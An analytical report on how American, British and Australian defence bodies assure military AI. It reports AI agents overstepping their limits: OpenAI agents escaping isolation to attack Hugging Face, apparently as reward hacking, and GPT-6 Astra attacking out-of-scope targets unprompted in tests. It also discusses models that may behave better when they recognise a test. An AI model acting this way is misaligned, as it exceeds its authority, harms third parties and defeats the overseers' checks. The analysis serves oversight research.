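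That motive is close to the reward hacking on the Australian list. The attack also showed that a technical limit was missing or had failed, since isolated agents should not have been able to reach each other or Hugging Face. DARPA's enforced constraints were meant to prevent this sort of fault, but nobody had demonstrated them on anything like a group of software agents. CLARA could not have helped, because DARPA expected it to start on 22 June, only 19 days before the attack began.

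Oversight failed separately. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. The British rule that a misbehaving system must be taken out of use is a good one, but it would have had no effect during those nine days because the people who had to apply it didn't know they needed to.

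Adding more readers would hardly have solved this. At 30 seconds each, 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Scalable oversight therefore requires software that picks out the messages worth reading, and somebody with the duty and authority to act on them. Researchers in the algorithmic tradition know how to build that kind of software, while those in the socio-technical tradition call for giving somebody that responsibility.

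#### Simulated attacks that nobody requested

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's civilian body for testing frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assigned scope, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were run in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests and outputs, switched off.

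The test therefore measured what the model tended to do without one layer of protection, not how often the released product would do it. If the runs were independent, a force that gave Astra ten such tasks would still have about a 97 per cent chance of at least one unrequested attack, compared with 48 per cent for the older model. The more capable model behaved worse in this test, so the limit on scope has to come from outside the model rather than from its own restraint.

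Unlike in July, an outside body looked for the behaviour, found it in a simulation and reported it, so the oversight worked in an important respect. The public report came on 28 September, 25 days after the start of the release that OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI may well have had the result earlier, but a defence ministry that depended on published findings would not have had it until the report came out.

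#### The Medicare portal

The June 2026 access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raises the same two questions about a government system. If an agent could enter without authority, a technical limit was missing, whatever the agent's aim. If the people responsible learned of it late, or from outsiders, their monitoring or reporting also failed. These faults can occur separately and need different remedies, such as stricter access controls for the first and a duty to report within a day for the second. Without firm answers to both questions, the Medicare case is weaker evidence than the other two about which kind of assurance would have helped.

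Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that by early August American officials and companies were developing safety measures together in secret, while lawmakers criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy. This suggests that no ready-made control was available, though it doesn't show that earlier defence research was useless.

### From civilian cases to military use

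None of these cases involved an armed force, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often a military agent would exceed its orders. Military networks are often separate from the internet, users have narrower permissions, and staff are subject to military discipline, all of which could reduce the risk.

One reason to take the cases seriously is that the American and British armed forces are adopting the same kind of model. Tendencies from the model's training will carry over into military use unless somebody removes them.

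It is reasonable to infer that military users may also want a version with fewer restrictions. A cyber unit has lawful reasons to request things that a public chatbot should refuse, and the US defence department now seeks contracts that allow any lawful use. For such a unit, a test with the cyber classifiers off may be closer to real conditions than a test of the public product.

Separation from the internet is a protection only if it holds, and OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated. On a military network, an agent that went beyond its task might reach fewer machines, but those machines could hold targeting data, and classification would make the agent's actions harder for outsiders to notice. The operators of a logistics system on a secret network couldn't publicly disclose an attack the way Hugging Face did.

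The cases suggest that a commander should not rely on instructions alone to keep a capable agent within its task, and should want proof that the boundary holds and an alarm that someone will respond to. They do not show how often the boundary would matter in military work. Finding that out would require tests on military tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. There was a precedent in 2015, when American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Engineers had written that software deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to recognise a test from its training.

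If a model can recognise tests, its measured failure rate may be far too low. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then see it misbehave in only about 1 per cent of trials. If they see three failures in 300, they would usually conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 2.6 per cent, when it is almost four times that. More trials of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

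None of the defence texts named the risk that a model might behave better in a test because of cues in the test itself. The Ministry of Defence came nearest. It requires teams to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences between a test environment and the final operational system, though that passage is about matters such as different computers and sensor inputs. The ministry also warns that AI "can cue on different features of the data than a human" when teams use artificial data. A careful reader could infer from the two passages that an artificial test may contain cues its designers haven't noticed, and that the model may respond to them, but the ministry didn't draw that conclusion.

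Devitt and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. The remark applies to every program and would not have led anyone to suspect that the test itself might change the result. DARPA's published aims for AIQ don't mention this problem either, although DARPA wants to establish when a model's capabilities "will or will not manifest". A guarantee of that kind would have to cover capabilities that disappear only during testing.

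The British duty to monitor performance in use offers some protection because it doesn't rely on the test. Monitoring helps only if the model can't detect which of its actions people are watching, and if an early failure in service is tolerable. Such a failure is usually tolerable in a tool that drafts letters, but may not be in one that can fire a weapon or enter another country's network.

The Astra result is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the model sometimes recognised the simulation and behaved well because of it, 29.2 per cent understates the rate under real conditions. If it attacked more freely because it could tell that no real company would suffer, the figure overstates it. The test was still useful because it found a worrying behaviour, which is much stronger evidence of risk than a clean result would have been of safety.

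### Persuasive wrong answers

The Australians anticipated the human side of this risk. Devitt and colleagues blamed automation bias on users having too much confidence in what AI presents to them, and noted that some explanations make people less sceptical. They asked what an operator should make of a machine that reports 65 per cent confidence, and said that conveying a machine's uncertainty without overloading people was an unsolved problem. They identified the overconfidence that would leave users vulnerable to fluent, well-organised falsehoods, though they did not foresee software that writes them.

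Later texts describe the exact risk. The Ministry of Defence warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may lead operators to make poor decisions. When DARPA announced AIQ in May 2024, it pointed out that nobody can guarantee that a chatbot will answer correctly. Both descriptions are accurate, but by then the problem was already familiar to ordinary ChatGPT users.

The British controls are sensible. When AI gives advice, the team should identify other sources of the same information. When it supports an important or risky decision, a subject expert should make additional checks. Both are recommendations, not requirements, and the evidence on human checking is mixed. In the study of teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors. If 50 of a model's 1,000 answers were wrong, checkers who did that well would catch 22 and miss 28. An analyst who looks up each claim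 in an independent source ought to do better than one who merely reads the answer and finds it convincing, but this takes up time that the model was meant to save.

CLARA's approach could remove persuasive, fluent arguments that are invalid, but valid arguments from false premises would still pass. Grosof presented the programme as exploratory research, so it is not yet a working control.

### Updates that nobody announces

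A supplier may improve a model on most tasks but make it worse at one that matters to a particular unit. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the unit may notice only that the model's answers have changed.

DARPA recognised in 2017 that a system could change after its approval, and it wanted a measure of assurance that could "evolve with the system". But it had in mind a vehicle that learned in service and whose owner would have its design, sensors and monitors. The programme's monitors looked for changes in the data that the system received. Such a monitor could miss an update to a general-purpose model, because the update changes the model while the questions put to it stay the same.

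In Canberra, Devitt and colleagues anticipated part of the risk. Their concerns about suppliers were mostly about bad faith or dependence, and they warned of hidden back doors, attacks through a vendor, and Australia's reliance on foreign companies. These warnings did not cover routine updates from an honest supplier.

The most relevant rule is the British requirement to retest a system after an update. The Ministry of Defence also requires the same confidence in externally acquired AI as in its own. Retesting is useful only if someone knows about the update, and the directive does not explicitly require suppliers to announce updates. This section does not examine contract terms.

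A unit could use a fairly simple test to detect updates that make a model less accurate. It could keep a secret set of 400 questions from its own work and put them to the model every week. If the model normally gets 95 per cent right and the unit investigates whenever the score falls to 372 or lower, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one week in twenty. If an update cuts the model's true accuracy to 90 per cent, the unit will notice in the first week about 98 times in 100. The test requires no new mathematics and no access to the model's internals, and DARPA also wants AIQ to work without that access.

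The method detects only changes that affect scores on the chosen questions, so it could miss an update that made the model more willing to exceed its authority. Still, of the measures on this list, it is the closest to a control that a unit could start using immediately. None of the defence documents describes it, although the British monitoring rules would justify it.

### From the office to the operations room

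The last risk can arise even when the model has no fault: an office assistant can come to be used for planning operations without anyone deciding to introduce an AI system for that purpose. For example, a captain uses an AI office assistant to tidy up the minutes of a meeting. The next month she asks it to condense ten patrol reports, and it does this well. In the third month, short of time, she asks it which of four villages the next patrol should search.

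Paragraph 11 of JSP 936 excludes everyday office software, such as Microsoft's Copilot, from the directive's scope as long as its output carries little risk. The directive does cover decision-support tools, including software that helps to develop courses of action or allocate tasks. The Ministry of Defence describes its examples as "non-definitive" and asks for a pragmatic interpretation.

The exemption applies to particular uses of a product, not to the product itself. Using the software for the minutes is exempt, but using the same software to choose the village almost certainly isn't. This is the right principle, because assessing the ethical risks of every spelling correction would be unworkable for the ministry, and exempting a product completely would be reckless.

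It is unclear who would notice that an exempt tool has come within the directive's scope. The directive requires a fresh look at human control and accountability when a system is used in a new context, and another risk assessment when its scope changes materially. Before anyone reuses a model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they understand its known weaknesses. But these duties fall on people who are already managing a system under the directive, and an exempt tool may have no risk rating, project team or risk owner. A footnote leaves responsible use, including security and checking the output, to the user. The captain, who is busy planning a patrol, is therefore the only person certain to know that the tool has come within scope.

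Individual judgement is a weak safeguard when many people use such a tool. Suppose 20,000 staff each ask it five questions a day, and one question in 1,000 affects an operation. Of the 100,000 questions asked each day, 100 would be operational. If users correctly recognise and report 90 per cent of those, ten a day still bypass the directive.

DARPA's runtime monitors wouldn't help much either. They look for unfamiliar inputs, and a question about four villages looks much like other questions about four villages. The consequence of a wrong answer has changed, but that doesn't appear in the text. Devitt and colleagues' warning about technology that has so far worked reliably applies to the captain, but they treated combat and administration as separate settings and did not describe one tool moving between them.

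This is the clearest case of the socio-technical approach failing at what it is meant to address, since the problem is one of organisation, habit and responsibility. The British text acknowledges the boundary but assigns no one to monitor it. A better control would combine both approaches. The ministry could give each exempt tool an owner who samples its logs for operational questions, and engineers could prevent the planning software from accepting text from an office tool unless the text carries an assessment reference number. The captain could still retype the answer, but she would know she was bypassing a rule.

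### What civilian evaluators and developers caught

A third possibility, for which the evidence is quite strong, is that civilian researchers anticipated these risks better than either defence tradition. The most specific part of the Australian safety passage came from a civilian paper. The AI Security Institute provoked and measured unrequested attacks before Astra's release, and METR reconstructed what OpenAI's agents had been doing. Both organisations studied a model's general tendencies without waiting for a defined military use, which suits a product with no fixed use.

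Developers have a more mixed record. Some prepare safety cases, which are assurance cases for the claim that releasing a frontier model, or running it internally, will not cause an unacceptable harm. They commonly argue either that the model lacks the ability to do the harm, or that it has the ability but safeguards would stop it. As models become more capable, developers can use the first argument less often and rely more on the second.

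The July attack shows how the second argument can fail. Any case that the evaluation was safe to run would have had to assume that the agents were isolated, and they were not. Writing that assumption down would have helped only if somebody had then tried to disprove it. The Australian risk matrix has the same weakness. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the attack public.

Evaluators may also find a tendency in a model without having the power to stop its release, and a civilian test doesn't show whether a tired operator will believe a wrong answer or whether a captain has started using her AI office assistant in the operations room. Their approach borrows from both traditions. Running a model many times in a simulation and counting its failures is technical measurement, similar to DARPA's 2017 proposal for simulations that elicit unanticipated behaviour. Giving that job to people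 who don't profit from the model is an institutional safeguard.

The socio-technical tradition named more of these risks than the algorithmic one, and named them more precisely, mainly because of the Australian workshop rather than the later British directive. Its lead on controls is much smaller. The British rules tell people to restrict, monitor, retest and withdraw a system, but they depend on somebody noticing when to do so. DARPA had a better idea for enforcing a boundary and had shown it working on a taxiing aircraft, but not on a general-purpose model. In the table, "partly" under the second test means that a control has worked on a simpler system, or works only under a condition that users can't count on.

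| Risk | Named before it appeared? | Control that works? |
|---|---|---|
| No complete specification or bounded domain | Yes, in the Australian method; half of it in Assured Autonomy | Partly: restricting the model to listed uses, at the cost of its generality |
| Action beyond authorised scope | Yes, most precisely in the Australian method; also in Assured Autonomy and JSP 936 | Partly: enforced limits worked on a taxiing aircraft, but isolation failed in July 2026 |
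| Different behaviour in a test | No; JSP 936 came nearest | No; monitoring in use helps only where an early failure is tolerable |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Partly: the Australian method described over-reliance, but not fluent falsehoods | Partly: expert checks catch some errors; CLARA has no results |
| Unannounced supplier updates | Partly: the Australian method covered hostile or foreign suppliers | Partly: JSP 936 requires retesting, if somebody knows about the update |
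| Drift from office to operational use | No; JSP 936 later drew the boundary | No; the user has to notice |

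## Why the smaller allies chose as they did

Limited money partly explains why Australia and Britain emphasise operators, law and accountable officials, since neither has an agency on DARPA's scale. But DARPA's assurance research cost much less than its total budget suggests, and Britain has found money for technical testing outside its defence ministry.

### What DARPA spends on assurance

DARPA has requested $5.039 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, 17 per cent more than its enacted budget for 2026. Most of its money goes to subjects other than AI. Its $4.1 billion request for 2023 included $883 million for microelectronics and $412 million for AI, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster ‘critical’ defense technologies*. The AI figure is hard to interpret because about 70 per cent of DARPA's programmes used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form, according to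 the Department of Defense (2024), which makes AI research hard to separate from the rest.

The budget of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme gives a better idea of the price of proofs and monitors. In its budget book of March 2019, DARPA listed $15.7 million for the programme in 2018 and $17.52 million in 2019, and requested $25.55 million for 2020, a total of about $59 million. The 2019 amount was about 0.5 per cent of the agency's funding, assuming that funding was close to the $3.50 billion the Congressional Research Service gives for 2021.

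Individual awards are even smaller. SRI, an American research institute, lists $2.02 million for its work on the programme in *ALES in Assured Autonomy*. CLARA's $2 million limit includes any money the team contributes, as Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* reports. BAE Systems won $3.9 million under the SABER programme to assess the cyber weaknesses of military AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

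| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All of DARPA, enacted | $4,322 million | 2026 |
| DARPA's AI efforts, requested | $412 million | 2023 |
| Assured Autonomy | $17.5 million | 2019 |
| ANSR | $9.6 million | 2023 |
| BAE Systems' award under SABER | $3.9 million | Whole contract |
| Kitware's award under AIQ | $3.7 million | Whole contract |
| SRI's award under Assured Autonomy | $2.02 million | Whole project |
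| Largest possible CLARA award | $2 million | Two years |

No equally detailed breakdown seems to be public for Dstl, DSTG or the Australian research centre that helped to run the Canberra workshop, so outsiders can't compare the three countries' spending on AI assurance in the same year and currency. They can still estimate whether an ally could afford a project of DARPA's size. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, a CLARA award pays for four people for two years. That is fewer than one in a thousand of Dstl's roughly 4,800 staff.

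*The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the technology trade association techUK, notes that the 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. One per cent of that would be £40 million, enough for about 26 of the largest CLARA awards at $1.30 to the pound. A shortage of money therefore can't explain why Britain would not fund a few such projects. This conclusion is less certain for Australia, which has a smaller economy.

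The explanation also depends on the assumption that socio-technical assurance takes few resources. In the trial of the Australian method, one person did most of the work in about eight weeks. Following the British directive properly would take far more work, because it requires a separate verification team, tests with users, and monitoring for as long as the system is in service. Proofs, by contrast, can take little work once the tools exist. A university team took two months to write the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition.

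### Many projects at once

DARPA's larger advantage may be that it can tolerate failed programmes. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) describes one part of the agency's budget, worth $395.3 million for 2019. That money was to fund 22 programmes, on subjects ranging from shared radio frequencies to software that catches phishing attacks. The average was about $18 million per programme, almost exactly the amount planned for Assured Autonomy.

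The number of programmes matters because most risky research doesn't work. Suppose each project has a 10 per cent chance of producing something an armed force can use, and that the projects succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one success among 22 projects is

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

With two projects, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. A research director with 22 projects can therefore expect at least one to work, while a director with two should expect both to fail and to have to account for that to a minister. A director with so few projects has good reason to prefer work that is almost certain to be useful, such as a checklist or advice on a particular purchase.

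DARPA also has rules that suit this kind of research. *DARPA AI Strategy*, by its deputy director (Highnam, 2018), describes a fund that supports several high-risk studies at once and takes less than three months from proposal to award. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress gave the agency flexible hiring and contracting powers, and its funding hardly changed between 1996 and 2021 after adjusting for inflation. Dstl, by contrast, has to recover its costs from customers. A naval customer who must decide by spring whether to buy a mine detector is unlikely to pay for mathematics that may help in ten years, however much money the navy has.

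DARPA also had people and tools from earlier programmes. Before Assured Autonomy, the agency had paid for work on fully verified operating systems for military vehicles and weapons. It described Assured Autonomy as an outgrowth of a programme on explainable AI. An ally that started in 2018 with the same $59 million would first have had to find or train many such specialists.

But the allies could benefit from the work without repeating it. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* reports that the programme released its tools through a platform for researchers and had international collaborations. An Australian university later won a share of DARPA's ASIMOV contracts. Dstl and DSTG could reasonably have let the Americans fund the proofs and spent their own time on questions that nobody else would answer for them, such as who in the Royal Navy accepts the risk. This is a guess, as no official appears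 to have described such a division of labour.

DARPA, with its large budget, funded research on people as well as on proofs. Its explainable AI programme, which studied how well people understood the reasons for a system's outputs, received $18.8 million in 2019, slightly more than Assured Autonomy. With DARPA's budget, the allies might still have spent much of their money on operators.

### Britain's civilian testers

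The AI Security Institute is the best evidence that Britain did not simply lack money for technical work. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, roughly twice what DARPA planned to spend on Assured Autonomy over three years. The institute's work is technical, and testing GPT-6 Astra required people who could build simulated networks, run the model in them many times and count the attacks.

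Ministers were therefore able to fund and recruit for technical work on AI once they had made it a priority. This does not prove that the Ministry of Defence could have done the same, because the institute may have hired some of the people the ministry needed, and specialists may prefer civilian jobs that allow them to publish. The institute also measures how models behave without proving that they behave correctly, so its existence shows that Britain could afford technical testing but not that it could build another DARPA.

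The institute may have reduced the need for a defence version, because if civilians measure a model's general tendencies, defence staff can concentrate on how a particular unit uses it.

A shortage of skills seems to be a bigger constraint than a shortage of money. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it has no set competency profiles for any AI role. Staff who lack the skills must bring in outside organisations to supervise them and help them learn. This is a partial solution at best, because a team needs some expertise to recognise poor advice.

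But a shortage of experts doesn't clearly favour either kind of assurance. A risk owner who cannot judge a statistical bound on a sonar program's misses will also struggle to judge whether a second search by human operators makes up for those misses. The shortage probably made duties easier to write than tests, since an official can assign responsibility for evidence without knowing what good evidence looks like.

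### What officials said, and other possible reasons

When British officials explained their policy, they did not mention saving money. In its cover note to JSP 936, the ministry says it needs to assure its leaders, its staff, Parliament and the public that it is adopting AI safely. It adds that responsible processes increase confidence between NATO allies, and that companies and universities must trust it to look after their technology responsibly. It also argues that thinking about ethics early removes obstacles to military success. The omission of money is only weak evidence that cost played no part, because few ministries would announce that they had chosen a policy because it was cheap.

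#### Treaty duties

Australia and Britain are parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires them to review the legality of new weapons. This treaty duty gives their lawyers an established role in discussions of military AI. The United States is not a party, but the practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because its defence department has required legal reviews of new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before governments adopted the protocol.

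The treaty also explains little of the British directive, because nothing in Article 36 would lead a ministry to assess the ethical risk of personnel software or to appoint senior officers for AI in 17 organisations. At most, the treaty helps to explain why both allies were used to asking legal questions early.

#### Parliament and the public

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires senior leaders to keep evidence of how they decided about ethical risks, so that ministers, and through them Parliament, can be confident that any use of AI is safe and follows policy. This fits the British preference for recording who made each decision and when. A minister answering a question about a failed mine detector could explain who accepted the risk and why, while a proof about the detector's code would help her only if the code had caused the failure.

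Yet DARPA's leaders also answer to a legislature, testifying before congressional committees, so scrutiny alone doesn't produce a system of risk owners. It may matter more who is under scrutiny, since a minister defends a system already in use, while DARPA's director mostly defends research that may never lead to a working system.

Public trust has a similar weakness as an explanation. JSP 936 states that defence "must also be seen to be ethical" and calls for as much transparency as security allows. Yet the Ministry of Defence has not published how many projects it has delayed or stopped, which it would have reason to do if it cared mainly about appearances. The concern about trust may be sincere, but it has influenced the rules more than it has influenced the evidence the ministry publishes.

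#### Working with allies

Britain's Ministry of Defence gives cooperation between allies as a reason for its AI principles, which it describes as closely aligned with NATO's. It also supports a NATO board that is developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Common standards would help if a British headquarters had to rely on another member's targeting aid.

However, the United States is also a NATO member, and it is the partner both allies most need to work with. A wish to fit in with the Americans can hardly explain why the allies differed from them. Australia isn't a member, so NATO's principles could have influenced it only indirectly.

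#### The job of a buyer

The best-supported explanation is that a buyer has to ask different questions than a research agency does. Whatever its budget, a buyer has to ask who will operate a machine, under what law, and who will answer for it. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues supports this explanation because it resembles the British approach even though it came from a far richer defence department.

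The smaller allies may never have made a deliberate choice. No official record appears to show Dstl or DSTG comparing proofs with operator studies and choosing the studies. Both organisations had spent decades advising on equipment, safety and law, and may simply have extended their usual methods to AI. If so, limited resources had much more effect on governments' decisions, long before, about what kind of research organisation to maintain than on how those organisations later approached AI.

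### Relying on a supplier's evidence

A buyer also depends on what its suppliers will disclose. The Ministry of Defence admits that bought AI can be harder to assure than ordinary software. Its teams may need to create extra means of assurance to fill gaps in the supplier's evidence. They must also require suppliers to demonstrate their competence, which for a safety-related model includes having suitable people, processes and experience.

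Most suppliers build on commercial or open-source software and data, which the ministry accepts it cannot always assure as well as software written to order. It asks those suppliers for "compelling arguments" that this material has not undermined confidence in the product. For example, if the sonar program used a free image library, the supplier might show that it had tested the exact version and checked it for known security faults.

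The rules on data are harder to reconcile. JSP 936 requires the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties, to be assured and documented. But contracts only "should" consider access to data and algorithms over the system's life. A team could therefore be required to document data that its contract gives it no right to see. The problem is manageable for 50,000 sonar images, but the developer of a large language model may have trained it on text from millions of websites and is unlikely to hand over a full list.

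The ministry also tells teams to check whether foreign export controls would restrict their freedom to maintain, modify or upgrade AI, and to include data in that check. A navy might own a sonar program and still need a foreign government's permission to retrain it with the original images. If permission were refused, the program's problems in muddy harbours would remain, even if the navy had the money and engineers to fix them.

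#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence department got into a dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the dispute was largely about limits on how the armed forces could use the models, particularly in some surveillance and warfare operations. It was still unresolved in October.

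The guest article for techUK calls the episode an assurance failure. It says the armed forces faced losing a system embedded across their operations, with no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate it. The company maintained that current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. The article argues that Britain is in an even weaker position because its testing organisations are scattered and under-resourced. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance, so the article's call for more spending warrants some caution.

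Better tests could have settled only part of this dispute. If both sides had agreed on a task and a tolerable error rate, they could have measured whether the model stayed within that rate. But tests could not determine whether a supplier may refuse to support a lawful use that it considers wrong. That depends on contracts and authority, and the question would arise even if the model had a perfect safety record.

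The dispute shows allies that the terms of use can change for reasons unrelated to how well a model works. An Australian headquarters that built its planning around one American model could lose access to it because of an argument in Washington. It could prepare by negotiating a notice period, keeping a second model ready, and rehearsing the work without either model. These precautions are organisational, and a small budget would not prevent the headquarters from negotiating notice or rehearsing.

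#### Eight companies on classified networks

The Pentagon has responded to dependence by using more suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put advanced AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that the department wanted to avoid lock-in to one vendor.

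Using more suppliers gives a department more bargaining power but also more testing to do. Suppose a department uses eight models for 20 tasks. It has 160 combinations to assess, and if each supplier updates its model four times a year, it has 640 assessments a year to make or justify skipping. Edwards reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had reached more than 1.3 million users within five months and had supported hundreds of thousands of AI agents, so the real number of tasks is surely far higher than 20. A smaller ministry might be safer with two models it tests thoroughly than with eight it barely knows.

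But it would have less power over those two suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. One contract at that limit is worth as much as 100 of the largest CLARA awards. A company may change a product or open its records for a customer of that size, but refuse to for an order of a few million pounds.

#### The Senate bill

In October 2026 two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed using that purchasing power to obtain information. Vincent describes the main terms of their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The defense secretary would have 180 days to issue rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Those companies would have to report:

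- who has access to a model's weights and training
- cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt
- national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material

They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

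This would partly address the problem of unannounced updates, but 90 days is a long time to wait to hear about one. The reporting deadlines also depend on the company noticing the problem. If the seven-day rule had applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the seven days could not have started before 20 July, when OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could have waited until 27 July to report the attack, 11 days after Hugging Face made it public.

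The bill was only a proposal, and Vincent mentions no duty to pass the reports to allies. Australia and Britain could copy the reporting duty, but a $100 million threshold might exempt most of their suppliers. They would do better to base the duty on how much harm a system could cause, which the British risk ratings are already meant to measure.

### What access each kind of evidence needs

Some kinds of evidence require more cooperation from a supplier than others. This table applies to a buyer who uses a commercial model on the supplier's computers under an ordinary contract.

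| Evidence | What the buyer needs | Would it usually have this? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The weights, the exact version and details of how the computer rounds numbers | No |
| Runtime monitor | Live inputs, calibration data that match the tested conditions, and a way to interrupt the system | Partly |
| Test of capability | Permission to run many private tests on a version that stays fixed | Partly, since the supplier may update the model |
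| Assurance case | Records of the training data, development and known faults | Only what the supplier discloses |
| Study of operators | The product as staff will use it, with logs of what they did | Mostly |
| Weapons review | Test results for the version that troops will receive | Only if the contract provides them |

A buyer that cannot inspect a model's inner workings can still choose its operators, limit its tasks and decide who may stop it. Importing countries therefore have a practical reason, besides cost, to emphasise socio-technical assurance. The problem is older than today's language models, since participants in the Canberra workshop had already raised concerns about foreign suppliers.

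Better access to a large language model would not be enough to formally verify it. Some developers publish their models' weights, so any ministry can download and inspect them, but these models are far bigger than the networks that verification tools can handle. Buyers would probably benefit most from negotiating a fixed version, with notice before each change and enough time to repeat their own tests.

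Operator studies also require usage logs, not just access to the model. To find out whether analysts catch a model's errors, testers must know which answers were wrong and which ones the analysts checked. If the supplier keeps the logs, the ministry may know that its staff use the model often but not whether they use it well. A contract could give the ministry those logs and, to protect military secrets, forbid the supplier to train on them.

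### Sharing tests through AUKUS

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, could supply some of the missing access. The three countries held their first joint AI trial in April 2023, using drones and ground vehicles to search for military targets in southern England. The British government reported that the teams exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. Each country could therefore examine at least some of another's models, which is much better than reading a performance summary.

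The United States also relaxed export licensing for much defence trade with both partners in 2024. This should make such exchanges easier, although some technologies remain excluded. Neither step gives an ally the weights of a commercial frontier model. The company owns the weights, and an American contract to use the model doesn't entitle the Pentagon to share them.

Test results may be easier to share than models, provided the partners share them in enough detail. Suppose the US Navy tests a mine detector on 900 images of dummy mines on sand and 100 of dummy mines on mud. It misses 18 on sand, or 2 per cent, and 12 on mud, or 12 per cent. The overall figure is 30 misses in 1,000, or 3 per cent. An Australian harbour has mud over 80 per cent of its seabed. If mines are equally likely to lie anywhere, the expected miss rate there is

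0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%

An Australian risk owner who received only the American total would expect less than a third as many misses as the navy should plan for. With the separate results, she could calculate the right figure without paying for a trial. She would also see that the figure relies on only 100 images of mud, so the true miss rate on mud could be anywhere from about 6 to 20 per cent, and she could spend her budget on more testing on mud.

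Her navy would still need to test its own operators, because they may have different training and less time to look at each image. It would also need to know that it had the same version of the detector, with the same restrictions, because an American version built for any lawful use might behave differently from the one its maker sells abroad.

The Ministry of Defence warns that partners may have developed AI in ways that do not fit British policy. Before British forces use foreign AI and data, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that they comply. The officer also needs a statement of ethical assurance. An American test report could support that statement, but a British official would have to make the judgement. A supplier may also treat its test results as confidential, so the allies would need permission to share them before the first country signs its contract.
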